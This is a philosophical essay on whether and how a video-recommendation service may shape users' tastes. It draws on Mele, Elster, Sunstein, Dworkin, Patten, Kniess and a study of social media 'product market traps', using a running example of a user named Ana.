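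Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, states a condition under which manipulation excuses someone for doing something. For years, the person's values must have ruled out even wanting to do it, and he must have been responsible for those values. Manipulators must then have changed them suddenly and radically without his consent, leaving him unable to do otherwise, or able to do so only because of values that they also gave him. This covers a kind woman who wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer, but not Ana, because the service would change her standards gradually and her old ones only made experimental films unattractive. Mele doesn't claim to describe every kind of manipulation that matters, so the fact that his condition excludes Ana doesn't justify policy B. But the condition offers little protection against slow shaping.

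A child also has no earlier standards by which she could have accepted or resisted her upbringing. In another of Mele's cases, Athena comes into existence by magic as an adult with beliefs, desires and values, and she can drop any of her values. Mele isn't sure that such a being is possible, but he thinks that if she is, her values may be her own even though she never chose them. He therefore requires only that a person not have the wrong kind of history. If he is right, parents don't wrong a child just by giving her standards she did not choose. It matters more whether she can revise them as she grows up.

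### Sour grapes

Standards can also go wrong without a manipulator. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people unconsciously adjust their preferences to what they can have. He contrasts it with character planning, in which someone recognises her limits and deliberately cultivates desires she can satisfy.

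The same thing can happen to second-order preferences. Suppose the service's licences for long documentaries expire and Ana can't afford another service. After a few months she comes to think that only snobs want to like documentaries, and she is relieved not to be one. Nobody tried to change her mind. If she had noticed the films were gone and decided to develop an interest in history podcasts instead, she would have been planning her character.

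Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never found a satisfactory way to distinguish adaptation from character planning. Elster sometimes calls adaptation purely causal, but character planning has causes too. He also calls adaptation unconscious, but people come to want food and sleep unconsciously too, and that is harmless. His third suggestion is that drives produce adaptive preferences, whereas higher-order preferences guide character planning.

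On this third suggestion, a change is acceptable if the person's second-order preferences guided it, which would suit a defender of deference. Colburn answers with an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She strongly dislikes washing his dishes but wishes she had no such disobedient desires, and this wish may lead her to suppress her dislike without noticing. A service that deferred to the wish would help her suppress it. Yet her dislike seems a better sign of what she wants for herself than her wish to be obedient.

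Colburn's own explanation is that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that people who have them are necessarily unaware of the real reason why. The fox could hardly say "I think these grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and go on thinking so. In the same way, Ana might drop her new opinion of documentary lovers if she realised it dated from the week the licences expired. But her new interest in podcasts would pass Colburn's test if she could say openly that she took them up because the films were gone.

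A service could exploit adaptive preferences without trying to persuade anyone. It could remove whatever is unprofitable, wait for people to stop wishing they wanted it, and then report that its users are content. Before relying on Ana's new standards, it should therefore tell her why the documentaries disappeared, make them available again for a few weeks, and ask her what she thinks. This wouldn't work as well for the wife in Friedman's example, who might still be ashamed of not wanting to do the dishes even if her husband offered to do them himself.

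### Limits on method

If neither Ana's scores nor any one set of her standards can reliably separate B from C, the service could follow rules about how it may influence her. People usually tell teachers from cult leaders partly by their methods. The rules could require the service to influence her openly, give her reasons, and let her undo the influence. Policy C follows all three rules and policy B follows none, at least if B leaves Ana unable to take criticism of these films seriously. Whether a policy follows these rules doesn't depend on what she thinks afterwards.

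Openness prevents secret repetition and allows other people to object to what the service is doing. But Ashton and Franklin think a person can be manipulated even if she knows the method and how it works. For example, a campaign to make smokers feel dirty can still work by shame even if its purpose is printed on every poster.

Limiting the service to giving reasons would rule out such a campaign, or at least the part that relies on shame. But the service could still select its reasons, and a year of true statements in favour of experimental films might mislead Ana as badly as a few lies. The limit can also rule out too much. Children learn patience and fairness largely through practice, and the student who promised herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony wasn't responding to an argument about music. Franklin and colleagues add that the demand for calm, rational reflection is itself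 a second-order preference. Some people feel they learn what they really want in the more emotional parts of their lives, and might reject a service that influenced them only through arguments.

Reversibility protects people against mistakes, including the shaper's. But nobody can easily unlearn how to read, and few readers would want to. Indoctrination may also leave someone able to go back but unwilling to. It matters more whether Ana can seriously consider giving up her new standards, as Athena could. As with the music student, it helps if she can hear from people outside the course and leave whenever she likes.

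A fixed list of forbidden methods will sometimes block what people reasonably want. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly undermines autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. The smoker who told her hypnotist to use whatever worked is a realistic example. She can waive the limit on hidden influence because she made up her mind before the hypnotist had influenced her. If he had spent the previous year making his patients indifferent to his methods, their permission would be worth much less. So a person should be able to waive these limits, but the more a shaper has influenced her views about its methods, the less it should rely on her permission.

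### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran suggest limiting how much a system may change people, as well as how it does so. They let θₜ stand for a person's preferences at time t, from passing wants to long-term values. They then compare the system's policy, π, with a baseline policy, π₀. The system's influence at time t is the distance between the preferences that one would expect under the two policies:

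Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]).

Here E means the expected value and d is some measure of distance. The policy is admissible only if

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δmax at every t.

B is a budget for total influence, and δmax is supposed to limit how fast preferences change.

Suppose we measure how much Ana values experimental films on a scale from 0 to 10, and that she would stay at 2 under the baseline. The service raises this by one point a month for four months and then stops. Its influence in those months is 1, 2, 3 and 4, which adds up to 10. If she stays at 6, each later month adds another 4, so the total is 18 after six months and 22 after seven. If the limit is 20, the service exceeds it in the seventh month, although it has done nothing since the fourth. This happens because the formula counts how long a change lasts as well as how large it is. That may be sensible for a harmful craving,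 but it also penalizes education with lasting effects.

The second limit doesn't quite restrict speed either, because Δ(t) measures how far Ana is from the baseline, not how far she has moved since last month. If δmax is 4, the service may move her four points in the first month, as long as she goes no further. To restrict speed, the limit would have to apply to the change from one month to the next. The formula can also miss influence because it uses expected values. If a policy were equally likely to raise or lower Ana's score by two points, the average would stay at 2 and the formula would register no influence.

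These details could probably be fixed, but choosing the bounds and the baseline is harder. Policies B and C move Ana the same distance, so a budget small enough to stop the indoctrinator also stops the teacher, unless the indoctrinator works faster. Kanwal and Tran leave the bounds, the distance measure and the baseline open, and say that each choice reflects both factual assumptions and moral commitments. They suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also point out that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. A programme that helped a violent man change completely would use far more of its budget than one that hardly affected him.

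Kanwal and Tran don't expect the budget to be enough on its own. They also propose, among other constraints, that a system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences, and that people should endorse the outcome afterwards. The rule about factual errors would stop policy B if it relied on false claims, but the endorsement rule wouldn't stop it, because Ana rates the result at 9. A patient indoctrinator who avoided factual errors could therefore satisfy both constraints and stay within the budget.

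A limit on how fast the service can change Ana's standards would still be worth having. If they change slowly, she and her friends have time to notice and object, and the service's operators have time to discover a mistake. She could choose the limit herself when she joins. She should be able to lower it immediately but raise it only after a month without personalisation, so that the service can't easily persuade her to raise it. People who have never thought about the matter would probably keep the default, which somebody else would have to choose.

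## May a majority's view of good taste decide what everyone is shaped to want?

If a service needs a default for people who have never said what they want, an obvious choice is whatever most other people say they want to want. Many shapers also can't treat people separately, even when they know a lot about them. A school class has one reading list, and a broadcaster with a single channel shows everyone the same programme. A shaper that tries to defer to individuals can therefore end up deferring to a majority.

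Suppose a town has one television channel, 100 viewers and 100 hours of airtime a month. Sixty of the viewers wish they liked documentaries, as Ana does. Twenty-five like quarrel shows and are content with that, and fifteen wish they liked religious programmes. The channel could count what each viewer wants for herself and divide the airtime in proportion. Or the whole town could vote separately on what each viewer should come to like. If the sixty think documentaries are good for everyone, they will win all 100 votes, including the forty about people who want something else.

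| Hours a month | Documentaries | Quarrel shows | Religious programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting what each viewer wants for herself | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Majority vote on each viewer's tastes | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Under the second schedule, the channel doesn't defer to the forty, because other people's preferences decide how it shapes them. The first schedule can also change their tastes. A religious viewer who switches on at a random time will find a documentary six times out of ten, and over the years she may grow fond of them. But the channel can truthfully tell her that it shows documentaries because other viewers asked for them, not to change her.

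### What viewers want as citizens

Sunstein argued for giving collective choices more authority in "Legal Interference with Private Preferences" (1986), "Republicanism and the Preference Problem" (1990) and "Preferences and Politics" (1991). He was criticising the view that a government should simply satisfy the preferences people reveal as consumers. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* (Ferejohn, 1993) quotes the three kinds of case in which Sunstein thought the law should override those preferences. The first on his list covers collective judgements, including considered beliefs, altruistic goals and aspirations for social justice. The other two are cases where people have adapted to unfairly limited options, and cases where choices that seem good at the time harm a person over her lifetime, as with addiction.

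Sunstein pointed out that people who watch situation comedies may still support public money for serious programmes, and that people who never visit a national park may want the law to protect it. He gave several reasons to take their votes seriously, though an economist might say that their viewing shows what they really want, because they give up almost nothing by voting for better television. People may use the law to act on their second-order preferences, or to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. They may be willing to pay for something only if everyone else pays too. Political debate may also give them information and arguments they don't get while choosing a programme after work.

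Pangle (1990) agreed with this part of the case in *Comments on Cass Sunstein's Republicanism and the Preference Problem*. He thought that people acting as citizens rather than consumers are more likely to follow their moral aspirations, and even a longing to change their own preferences, and may judge their own failings more sternly.

The argument applies well to broadcasting, because broadcasters funded by advertising have little reason to care whether Ana wishes she watched something else. Sunstein therefore questioned the usual resistance to regulating them. He was willing to consider measures such as the fairness doctrine, an American rule that until 1987 required broadcasters to cover public controversies and present contrasting views.

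However, people can vote for better television for different reasons. Suppose the town votes on a tax to pay for documentaries, and all sixty vote in favour. Twenty-five of them want help with their own tastes. Twenty already enjoy documentaries now and then, and will pay for more if everyone else does. The other fifteen think that people who watch quarrel shows need improving. Without those fifteen votes, the tax would get 45 out of 100 and fail. Sunstein's points about second-order preferences and shared costs are reasons to respect the first 45 votes, but they don't obviously apply to the last fifteen.

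### What a majority may not decide

Sunstein considered the objection that his view would let a majority tyrannise a minority. In his example, a majority wants the law to require high-quality television and to ban violent shows, which a substantial minority wants to watch. He thought the minority's loss was unfortunate, but that a general rule against such laws would deny the majority an important part of self-government. He added that the law should probably remove the minority's options only if nothing less restrictive would achieve the same end.

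He also described three situations in which the majority's judgement should not prevail. A majority may not take away rights such as political speech, or others fundamental to a person's autonomy or welfare. It may not enforce a morally objectionable aspiration, such as a wish to prevent interracial marriage. And some laws a majority passes to control itself, such as the prohibition of alcohol, may have bad side effects or weaken people's self-control.

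Sunstein's condition about less restrictive means protects the forty viewers quite well. Under the proportional schedule, the sixty get two hours of documentaries an evening, which is probably enough for anyone trying to acquire a taste for them. The sixty would gain only a change in their neighbours from the other forty hours.

Pangle, by contrast, criticised Sunstein for being too timid. Sunstein said he drew on classical republicanism, a tradition concerned with citizens' character as well as their rights. Pangle replied that classical republicans also prized patriotism, military service, deference to elders, chastity and above all religion, and that Sunstein had left all of these out.

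Pangle's list is a problem for anyone who defends collective aspirations mainly with examples like documentaries. Suppose that sixty viewers in the next town, after as much reflection and debate as the sixty in Ana's town, want everybody to love religious programmes. Someone who supports the majority in Ana's town but opposes this one can't be relying only on the authority of majorities. He must think that documentaries are better to love, or that the second majority would violate a right. Sunstein could accept this, since he never claimed that a majority's approval makes an aspiration good. But then his second exception requires officials to judge which aspirations are objectionable, and how far a liberal state may rely on such judgements is controversial.

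Ferejohn describes a more practical doubt, which he calls Burkean after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of revolution. It is hard to know how a policy will change people's preferences, and officials who did know might still choose badly. The town might find that showing a hundred hours of documentaries a month makes people hate documentaries. This doubt is a reason for the town to prefer small changes that it can reverse. It doesn't show that the channel should follow the market instead, because, as Ferejohn adds, a Burkean need not trust social and economic processes any more than government.

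### Wishes about other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) explained what seems wrong with the last fifteen votes for the tax. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what someone will have or enjoy herself, from external preferences, about what other people should have or how they should live. He imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes, and others want it because they think the theatre is immoral. If the town counts these preferences, swimmers benefit at the theatregoers' expense because of what other people admire or disapprove of.

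Applied to the channel, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A shaper that divides something scarce according to people's preferences should treat those people as equals.
2. It doesn't treat them as equals if some get a smaller share because others disapprove of how they live.
3. If it counts external preferences, people whose tastes others disapprove of will get a smaller share than their own wishes would have earned them.
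4. So it should not count external preferences.

Suppose each viewer casts one vote for what she wants for herself, and each of the sixty also casts one for what she wants other people to like. Documentaries then get 120 of the 160 votes, quarrel shows 25 and religious programmes 15. If the channel divides its airtime in proportion to these votes, they get 75, 15.6 and 9.4 hours respectively. The religious viewers lose more than a third of their time, although what they want for themselves hasn't changed.

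Dworkin called this a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart, in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979), replied that it is not. A viewer who wants documentaries for herself and also for her neighbours has two preferences, and the channel counts each once. If it ignored the second, it would leave out something she wants. The example gives Hart some support, because if the other forty viewers also get a second vote and use it to promote their own favourites, the totals are 120, 50 and 30, and the hours go back to 60, 25 and 15.

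But the forty get the hours back only if they use their second votes this way. If they leave those votes blank because they think other people's tastes are none of their business, they lose fifteen hours a month. It seems unfair to give people less airtime for declining to vote on what others like, even if the rule counts every preference exactly once.

Hart also denied that a majority that gets its way must be treating the minority as inferior. The sixty may regard the others as equals and sincerely believe that documentaries would enrich their lives. Hart thought the main wrong in restricting people's liberty is the loss of liberty itself, which can be just as bad when nobody feels contempt. That seems right, so the sixty can't defend themselves simply by showing that they mean well.

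In his response, "Rights as Trumps", Dworkin backed away from the charge of double counting and argued instead that anyone who claims to count everybody's preferences equally can't also act on a preference that some people should count for more. If many viewers adore a woman called Sarah and want the channel to give her wishes twice the usual weight, the channel can't do so and still count everyone equally. This argument doesn't quite fit the well-meaning sixty, who need not think that anybody's wishes should count for less. Dworkin covered their case with a "right to moral independence", under which nobody should get less of what a society distributes because officials or fellow citizens think her idea of a good life is wrong. The channel could therefore cut religious programmes because hardly anyone asked for them, but not because the sixty find them backward.

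A voter may have several motives and be unsure of them herself, so Dworkin didn't expect officials to sort the votes by motive. He thought this difficulty was a reason to have rights, which take some questions away from majorities when external preferences are likely to settle them. The town could guarantee every group of viewers airtime in proportion to its size, and then vote on everything else.

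If the channel ignores external preferences, it must also ignore generous ones, such as hearing viewers' wish for their deaf neighbours to have subtitles. Dworkin could answer that deaf viewers are entitled to subtitles no matter how many people sympathise with them. Entitlement is a better basis for subtitles than sympathy, because a deaf viewer in an unfriendly town needs them just as much.

### Sincere busybodies

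Valdman (2007), in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*, thinks that whether a preference deserves political consideration depends on whether it is autonomous. He rejects Dworkin's idea that only preferences about one's own enjoyment deserve it. In his view, the state has a prima facie duty, which other considerations can outweigh, to help people satisfy their autonomous preferences, because this is part of respecting them as persons. He gives the example of Mary, who wants to be a painter, a preference that fits the rest of her character and has an ordinary history. Jim prefers detective fiction to biographies, but he acquired this preference in the wrong way and it doesn't fit his character. Valdman chose painting and detective fiction because neither seems intrinsically better than the other, so if Mary has a stronger claim to help, it must be because her preference is autonomous.

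This test would help with part of the channel's problem. If twenty of the sixty wish they liked documentaries only because the channel has spent years making them ashamed of quarrel shows, those twenty people's wishes would count for less.

But the rest may want everybody to love documentaries, and this preference may be as autonomous as Mary's, since busybodies are often sincere and well informed. Valdman's duty would presumably require weighing their preference against what other people want for themselves. Suppose each of the fifteen religious viewers cares about her own tastes three times as much as each of the sixty does. The fifteen would then lose by 45 to 60, though they would have won by 45 to 40 against forty people. A higher weight would protect them against a larger crowd, but if it is only a weight, a large enough crowd could still outweigh it.

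How someone came to have a preference can show whether it is really her own, but not whose life it may govern. Dworkin's distinction between what people want for themselves and what they want for others addresses the second question. The channel could use both tests by ignoring what the sixty want for other people and giving less weight to what they want for themselves if the channel taught them to want it.

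### Apps that users would pay to lose

People can also want others to change without having a view about how others should live. If everyone in a theatre stands to see better, each person has to stand too, and most would prefer that everybody sat down. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found something similar among American college students who used TikTok and Instagram, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

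The researchers surveyed their main samples, which included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, in the summer of 2023. They asked each student how much money she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked how much she would need if all the other participating students at her university were also being asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether she would want all of these accounts, including her own, deactivated together, and how much she would pay or need to be paid for that.

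| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would choose an offer at random, and a student selected for the study would get it only if it was higher than the amount she had said she would accept. Asking for too much could lose her a deal she wanted and would not get her a better one. The collective deactivation was less certain, because it would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. On average, participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram.

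Bursztyn and colleagues call the situation a product market trap. Let u(1, X) be what someone gets from using a product when a share X of other people use it, and let u(0, X) be what she gets from staying away. If nobody uses the product, she gets 0. She is in a trap when

u(1, X) > u(0, X) and u(1, X) < 0.

Suppose a student called Bea rates a world without Instagram at 0 and using Instagram at −3. She rates staying off it at −10 if her friends use it, because she would miss their news and invitations. She gains 7 by joining, but she is still 3 worse off than if Instagram did not exist. A company that looked only at her behaviour would conclude that Instagram benefits her.

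The students might instead have disliked technology companies, or disapproved of how much time other people spend on their phones, which would be an external preference. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps, and the average user placed a large positive value on keeping them for everyone. So students don't object to everything on a phone, but a student could still disapprove of her friends' scrolling without minding that they look up directions. Better evidence comes from asking users who wished a platform didn't exist why they still used it. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

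The results may not apply to most users. Of the people who began the surveys, 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. According to the policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026), only 33% of the participating TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, although 60% would pay for everyone to leave it for a month. Perhaps many of them wanted a shared break from TikTok rather than its end.

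Collective action solves a coordination problem for students like Bea. It gives each of them something she wants for her own life, and nobody has to decide which pastimes are worthwhile. Such cases don't require departing from ordinary preferences as Sunstein does, and Ferejohn likewise thinks that a theory based on what individuals already want need not always oppose public efforts to change preferences. The 40% of TikTok users who would not pay for a shutdown would still lose something they enjoy. But they would be asked to give it up because of its effect on other students, not because they ought to have better taste, much as someone might ask a neighbour to turn down her radio.

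A voluntary agreement is preferable if it works. Suppose Bea's loss from staying off Instagram is proportional to the share of students still using it. If 60% of them leave together, including her, the loss falls from 10 to about 4, which is still worse than the 3 she loses now. If 75% leave, it falls to about 2.5 and she is better off. Fewer might be enough if her closest friends were among those who left. The students could sign an agreement that takes effect only when enough people have joined, so nobody would risk leaving alone.

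In the policy brief, Bursztyn and colleagues suggest voluntary schemes of this kind for groups such as students, and doubt that broad restrictions on adults make sense. Some of them have founded a company that organises shared breaks from social media, so they have a stake in the voluntary schemes.

It can be hard to tell a coordination problem from a dislike of other people's tastes. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a research summary, reports a survey about luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex. It found that 44% of people who had bought such brands for themselves would prefer a world without them, as would 69% of people who owned none. An owner may be tired of a competition that she can't leave on her own, while a non-owner may suffer from the comparison or just think the products are vulgar.

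We can separate these motives by asking whether someone would still want other people to change if their choices no longer affected her. Bea would probably stop caring how many students used Instagram if she moved abroad and lost touch with them. If she still wanted them all to give it up, she would have an external preference. Some of the sixty viewers may be in Bea's position, and might find it much easier to get into documentaries if their colleagues talked about them on Wednesday mornings. They could agree on a documentary to watch each Tuesday, which would require nothing of anyone who is happy with quarrel shows.

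### Guessing what a newcomer wants

Ana's service gives every user a separate screen, but when someone joins, it knows nothing about her. Suppose its users have the same wishes as the 100 viewers. If the service assumes that every newcomer wishes she liked documentaries, it will be right about 60 people in 100. If it guesses at random in the same proportions as its users' wishes, it will be right about

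100 × (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²) = 44.5 people in 100.

Going with the majority is therefore more accurate. Dworkin's objection doesn't apply, because the service treats what the sixty want for themselves as evidence of what a stranger is likely to want, rather than acting on what they want for other people.

The disadvantage is that the service guesses wrongly about every newcomer who wishes she liked religious programmes, whereas a random guess would be right about some of them. Defaults can also change what people want. In Sunstein's example, Mary comes to prefer whichever health plan she gets. Suppose that each year a fifth of the people whom the default doesn't suit come to prefer it. The number who wish they liked documentaries then rises over three years from 60 in every 100 to 68, about 74 and about 80. The managers could then say that four users in five support the default, although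 the default itself produced a quarter of that support.

To avoid this, the service should survey people when they join, before it has influenced them, and base its guesses on those answers. It could also ask each newcomer and show her a mixture until she replies. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that regulators could change the default number and type of notifications while letting users opt back in. That default would be less likely to weaken a minority's wishes than one designed to give everybody the same taste.

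The service should not use majorities in the same way for process preferences. Suppose 90 users in 100 don't mind hidden steering and ten object to it as strongly as Ana does. If the service wrongly assumes that a user objects, she misses a little convenience, which we can count as a harm of 1. If it wrongly assumes that she doesn't object, it steers her in a way she would have forbidden, which we can count as a harm of 20. Assuming that nobody objects causes a harm of 10 × 20 = 200, while assuming that everybody objects causes only 90 × 1 = 90. So the service should assume that a newcomer objects to hidden steering until she says otherwise, even though most users don't.

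Ana's neighbour has no such wish that the service could guess. If it made him fonder of documentaries because the majority want to be fonder of them, it would give him a goal that other people had chosen for themselves. Showing him a varied selection would at least let him discover documentaries without the service trying to make him love them.

### A channel for each viewer

If the town replaced its channel with a personalised service, the sixty could watch documentaries while the others watched quarrel shows and religious programmes. No one's viewing would take airtime from anyone else, so the sixty would no longer have a practical reason to limit what the others get. If they still wanted the service to change their neighbours' tastes, they would have to admit that they object to how their neighbours live, or explain how those tastes harm other people.

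But a service with unlimited airtime still has a limited budget. Suppose a good series costs 60,000 to make, whatever its subject. If the people who want it share the cost, each of the sixty pays 1,000 for a documentary series, while each of the fifteen pays 4,000 for a religious one. If the town pays out of taxes, it has to decide how to divide the money, which is the original problem again. Dividing it in proportion to what viewers want for themselves would be as fair as dividing the airtime that way, although the fifteen would wait longer for each new series.

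Personalisation also can't provide people to share a taste with. TikTok users needed to be paid $16 less to give up their accounts when other students were also being asked to leave, which suggests that much of what they valued was those students' presence. Someone who wishes she liked religious programmes may also want people to discuss them with, which a recommender system can't give her unless others watch them too. She can look for people who share her wish, but she isn't entitled to have the service make others share it.

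In *Republic.com* (2001), Sunstein argued that citizens of a democracy need some experiences in common, and should sometimes come across material they didn't choose. Wanting this is not quite the same as wanting to improve other people's taste. A viewer may want to live in a town where people know something about one another's concerns, and she can't bring that about by changing only what she watches herself. This might justify one shared programme a week, but not a hundred hours of documentaries. The shared programme wouldn't always have to be a documentary, either. If viewers took turns choosing it, the fifteen would choose it about one week in seven.

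## Can any rule for shaping tastes be neutral between ways of life?

Taking turns to choose the shared programme gives every viewer in the town the same say, but some ways of life may still do better than others. A moving documentary may win converts while a dull religious programme loses them. So whether the rule favours anybody depends on what counts as favouring. Liberal neutrality is the principle that a state should not favour one conception of the good (a view of what makes a life worth living) over another. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, describes critics and defenders of this principle as arguing about different things. Critics point out that every law helps some ways of life more than others, and defenders answer that they only asked for the reasons behind laws to be neutral.

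### Four kinds of neutrality

Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) distinguishes four things a neutral state might have to do. The last column applies them to Ana's video service.

| Neutrality of | A state breaches it if | Could the service satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | its policy makes one conception of the good more successful than others, and it does nothing to offset this | Hardly ever |
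| Aim | it adopts a policy in order to make some conception more or less successful | Easily |
| Justification | its basic reason for a policy is that some conception is better or worse | Easily |
| Treatment | its policies accommodate some conceptions more than others | It depends on what the service has to share out equally |

Almost everyone in the debate rejects neutrality of effect as impossible. Patten adds that liberals don't want it. Freedom to leave a boring or unpopular way of life makes it harder for that way of life to survive, and few liberals think that the state owes its followers compensation. But a state can take effects into account without equalising them. Kurtz (2007), in *Liberalism and Ethical Life*, imagines a government that plans its roads for drivers and ignores cyclists. Kurtz thinks the government should consider the burden on cyclists, and then explain or remove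 it, even if it has nothing against cycling. By the same standard, whoever runs a service that starts a new video every few minutes should consider how this affects people who like slow films.

Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification have the opposite defect of being too easy to satisfy. Patten's example is a government that makes the majority's religion official. Its legislators don't know whether the religion is true, but they expect citizens to respect the state more if it has a church. Their aim and their reasons are neutral, but the policy plainly favours one religion. The managers of Ana's service could be in a similar position. They promote quarrel clips because these keep people watching, and they would promote string quartets if those worked better. They can make a million people fonder of quarrels without any opinion on whether quarrels are worth loving.

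Under Patten's own proposal, neutrality of treatment, whether a state is neutral depends on what it gives to each way of life, not on how well each one then does. A state that taxes the equipment for one hobby at 15% and for its rival at 25% treats them unequally, even if nobody changes hobby. If a council opens a field to any team sport, it treats softball and cricket equally, even when the town has too few cricketers for a game.

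Equal treatment is harder to define on a video service. If the service ranks every video by the same formula, such as predicted viewing time, its managers can say that they apply one rule to all, but quarrel clips may still take up nearly all of the top of the screen. Patten values neutrality because he thinks people should have a fair opportunity for self-determination, which means a fair chance to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. Since this opportunity is owed to people rather than videos, we should ask whether the service gives each user comparable help with what she wants for her own life. The formula doesn't do this, because it gives Ana the same clips as her contented neighbour even though Ana wants to like something else.

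### People who would rather not be asked

Deference seems to meet this standard. A service that defers can help one user to love documentaries and another to love hymns without deciding which of them has the better life. When it helps Ana, it does aim to make documentaries more successful with her, which neutrality of aim seems to forbid. But it does this under a general policy of helping users develop whatever tastes they want. Similarly, a librarian can order a book on glaciers because a reader asked for it, without trying to promote interest in glaciers.

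The policy might still suit some people better than others. It works best for people who examine their desires and try to manage them. Leo, another user, lives on impulse and thinks that planning his tastes would spoil them. Miriam belongs to a religious community and believes her tastes should come from its traditions, as its elders explain them, rather than from her own reflection.

A defender can answer that Leo and Miriam have process preferences. Leo's is "surprise me, and don't ask me again", and Miriam's is "recommend whatever my elders recommend". The service can follow both, and needs to ask only once.

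This answer mostly works for Leo. It may be slightly absurd for him to have a policy of having no policies, but people do much the same when they tell a waiter to bring whatever is good. His instruction is hard to carry out, though, because he hasn't said what the surprises should be drawn from, and even a random choice would depend on what is in the catalogue. The service therefore has to use some standard of its own.

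It works less well for Miriam. She thinks the elders had authority before she was born, so it doesn't depend on her choosing them. If she gets tired of hymns one morning and cancels her instruction, the service will follow her wishes rather than the elders', even though until that morning she would have said she had no right to cancel. This makes her obedience a choice she can take back, and someone who believes in obedience could reasonably say that the service isn't neutral.

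Patten would probably accept this, because he doesn't claim that the justification for neutrality is itself neutral. He compares it to a country that stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. The country is neutral in the dispute, even though its reason for staying out isn't. Similarly, deference can rest on the view that people's own judgement about their lives matters and still be neutral between the tastes they choose. Patten also thinks that a state has no reason to be neutral towards conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination. So the elders can't demand that the service ignore Miriam if she cancels. She can ask it to delay any cancellation by a month, which gives her some protection against her own moods. That is less than she might want, since she would gladly have let the elders decide for good.

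Some users may also lose out because they find their wishes hard to put into words. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, discusses Will Kymlicka's concern about "norms of articulateness", a society's standards for expressing what one values. Kymlicka argued that dominant groups set these standards, so if the state judges ways of life, minorities have to defend theirs in the majority's terms, and much of the value gets lost.

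A text box where users describe the tastes they want could favour some ways of life in a similar way. Suppose 50 users wish they liked documentaries, and 50 wish they felt more at home with the devotional songs their grandparents sang. Forty of the first group write clear instructions, but only ten of the second group do. If the service divides its budget for new programmes according to the instructions it receives, documentaries get 80% of the money, although the groups are the same size. The box is open to everyone, but it favours groups whose members are more likely to write clear instructions, just as the field is open to every team sport but favours people who like team sports over those who prefer to walk.

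Patten suggests that when one facility can't serve everybody, a government can provide a range of comparable ones, such as a skateboard park, a swimming pool and squash courts. The service could likewise let people answer by choosing examples, by talking, or by naming someone whose taste they trust. These options don't help with Ana's neighbour, who has no such wish to express, so the service needs another rule for him.

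### Health, liberty and income

Kniess offers one, at least for governments. He thinks that a government can shape tastes and stay neutral if it is protecting generic goods, which are goods such as health, liberty and income that are useful for almost any plan of life. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government can't avoid influencing what people come to want.
2. It should not base this influence on any contested conception of the good.
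3. It can identify generic goods without judging anyone's plan of life, and it needs a list of them anyway to work out who is disadvantaged.
4. Some tastes threaten people's share of these goods.
5. So a government may discourage such tastes, and sometimes must, if it strikes a reasonable balance between the goods at stake.

The list could come from Rawls's primary goods, which are all-purpose means that citizens need, or from Sen's capabilities, which are real freedoms to do or be things, such as being well nourished. Kniess wants governments to secure adequate health for people, not to make them as healthy as possible.

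Kniess applies this to tobacco, which kills over eight million people a year. He considers campaigns that make smoking less acceptable, and plans to end it, for example by banning sales to anyone born after a certain date. Adult non-smokers would lose an option that very few of them take up; in one New Zealand study, only 1.4% of people aged 25 to 34 started smoking. Future people don't have the taste yet, and many would otherwise acquire it as teenagers and regret it. Current smokers have the strongest complaint, since they may lose a pleasure, part of their social life and some of their self-respect, although a ban by date of birth would still let them buy cigarettes. He thinks that if the policies are justified, it is mainly because of future people, whose number grows as we count more generations.

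The philosopher Gerald Gaus objected to anti-smoking policies on the grounds that people who all value health can still disagree about whether a pleasure is worth some ill health. Suppose a policy gives people 4 units of health and costs them 5 units of freedom. If health gets a weight of h and freedom gets the rest, the overall gain is

4h − 5(1 − h) = 9h − 5,

which is positive only if h is more than 5/9, or about 56%. Health and freedom are both on the list of generic goods, but the list doesn't contain h. Kniess grants that people weigh these goods differently, and would leave hard cases to democratic consultation. A vote would produce a value for h, but that value would then also govern the people who voted for a different one.

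Kniess's appeal to future people makes this problem less serious, because people who have never smoked have no attachment to cigarettes for the government to override. Some of them would still have grown up to prefer a short life with cigarettes to a long one without. His argument is strongest where almost any reasonable weighting of harms and pleasures gives the same answer. That is arguably true of tobacco, which does enormous damage and gives pleasures that people can often get in other ways. It is much less clear for wine or motorcycling.

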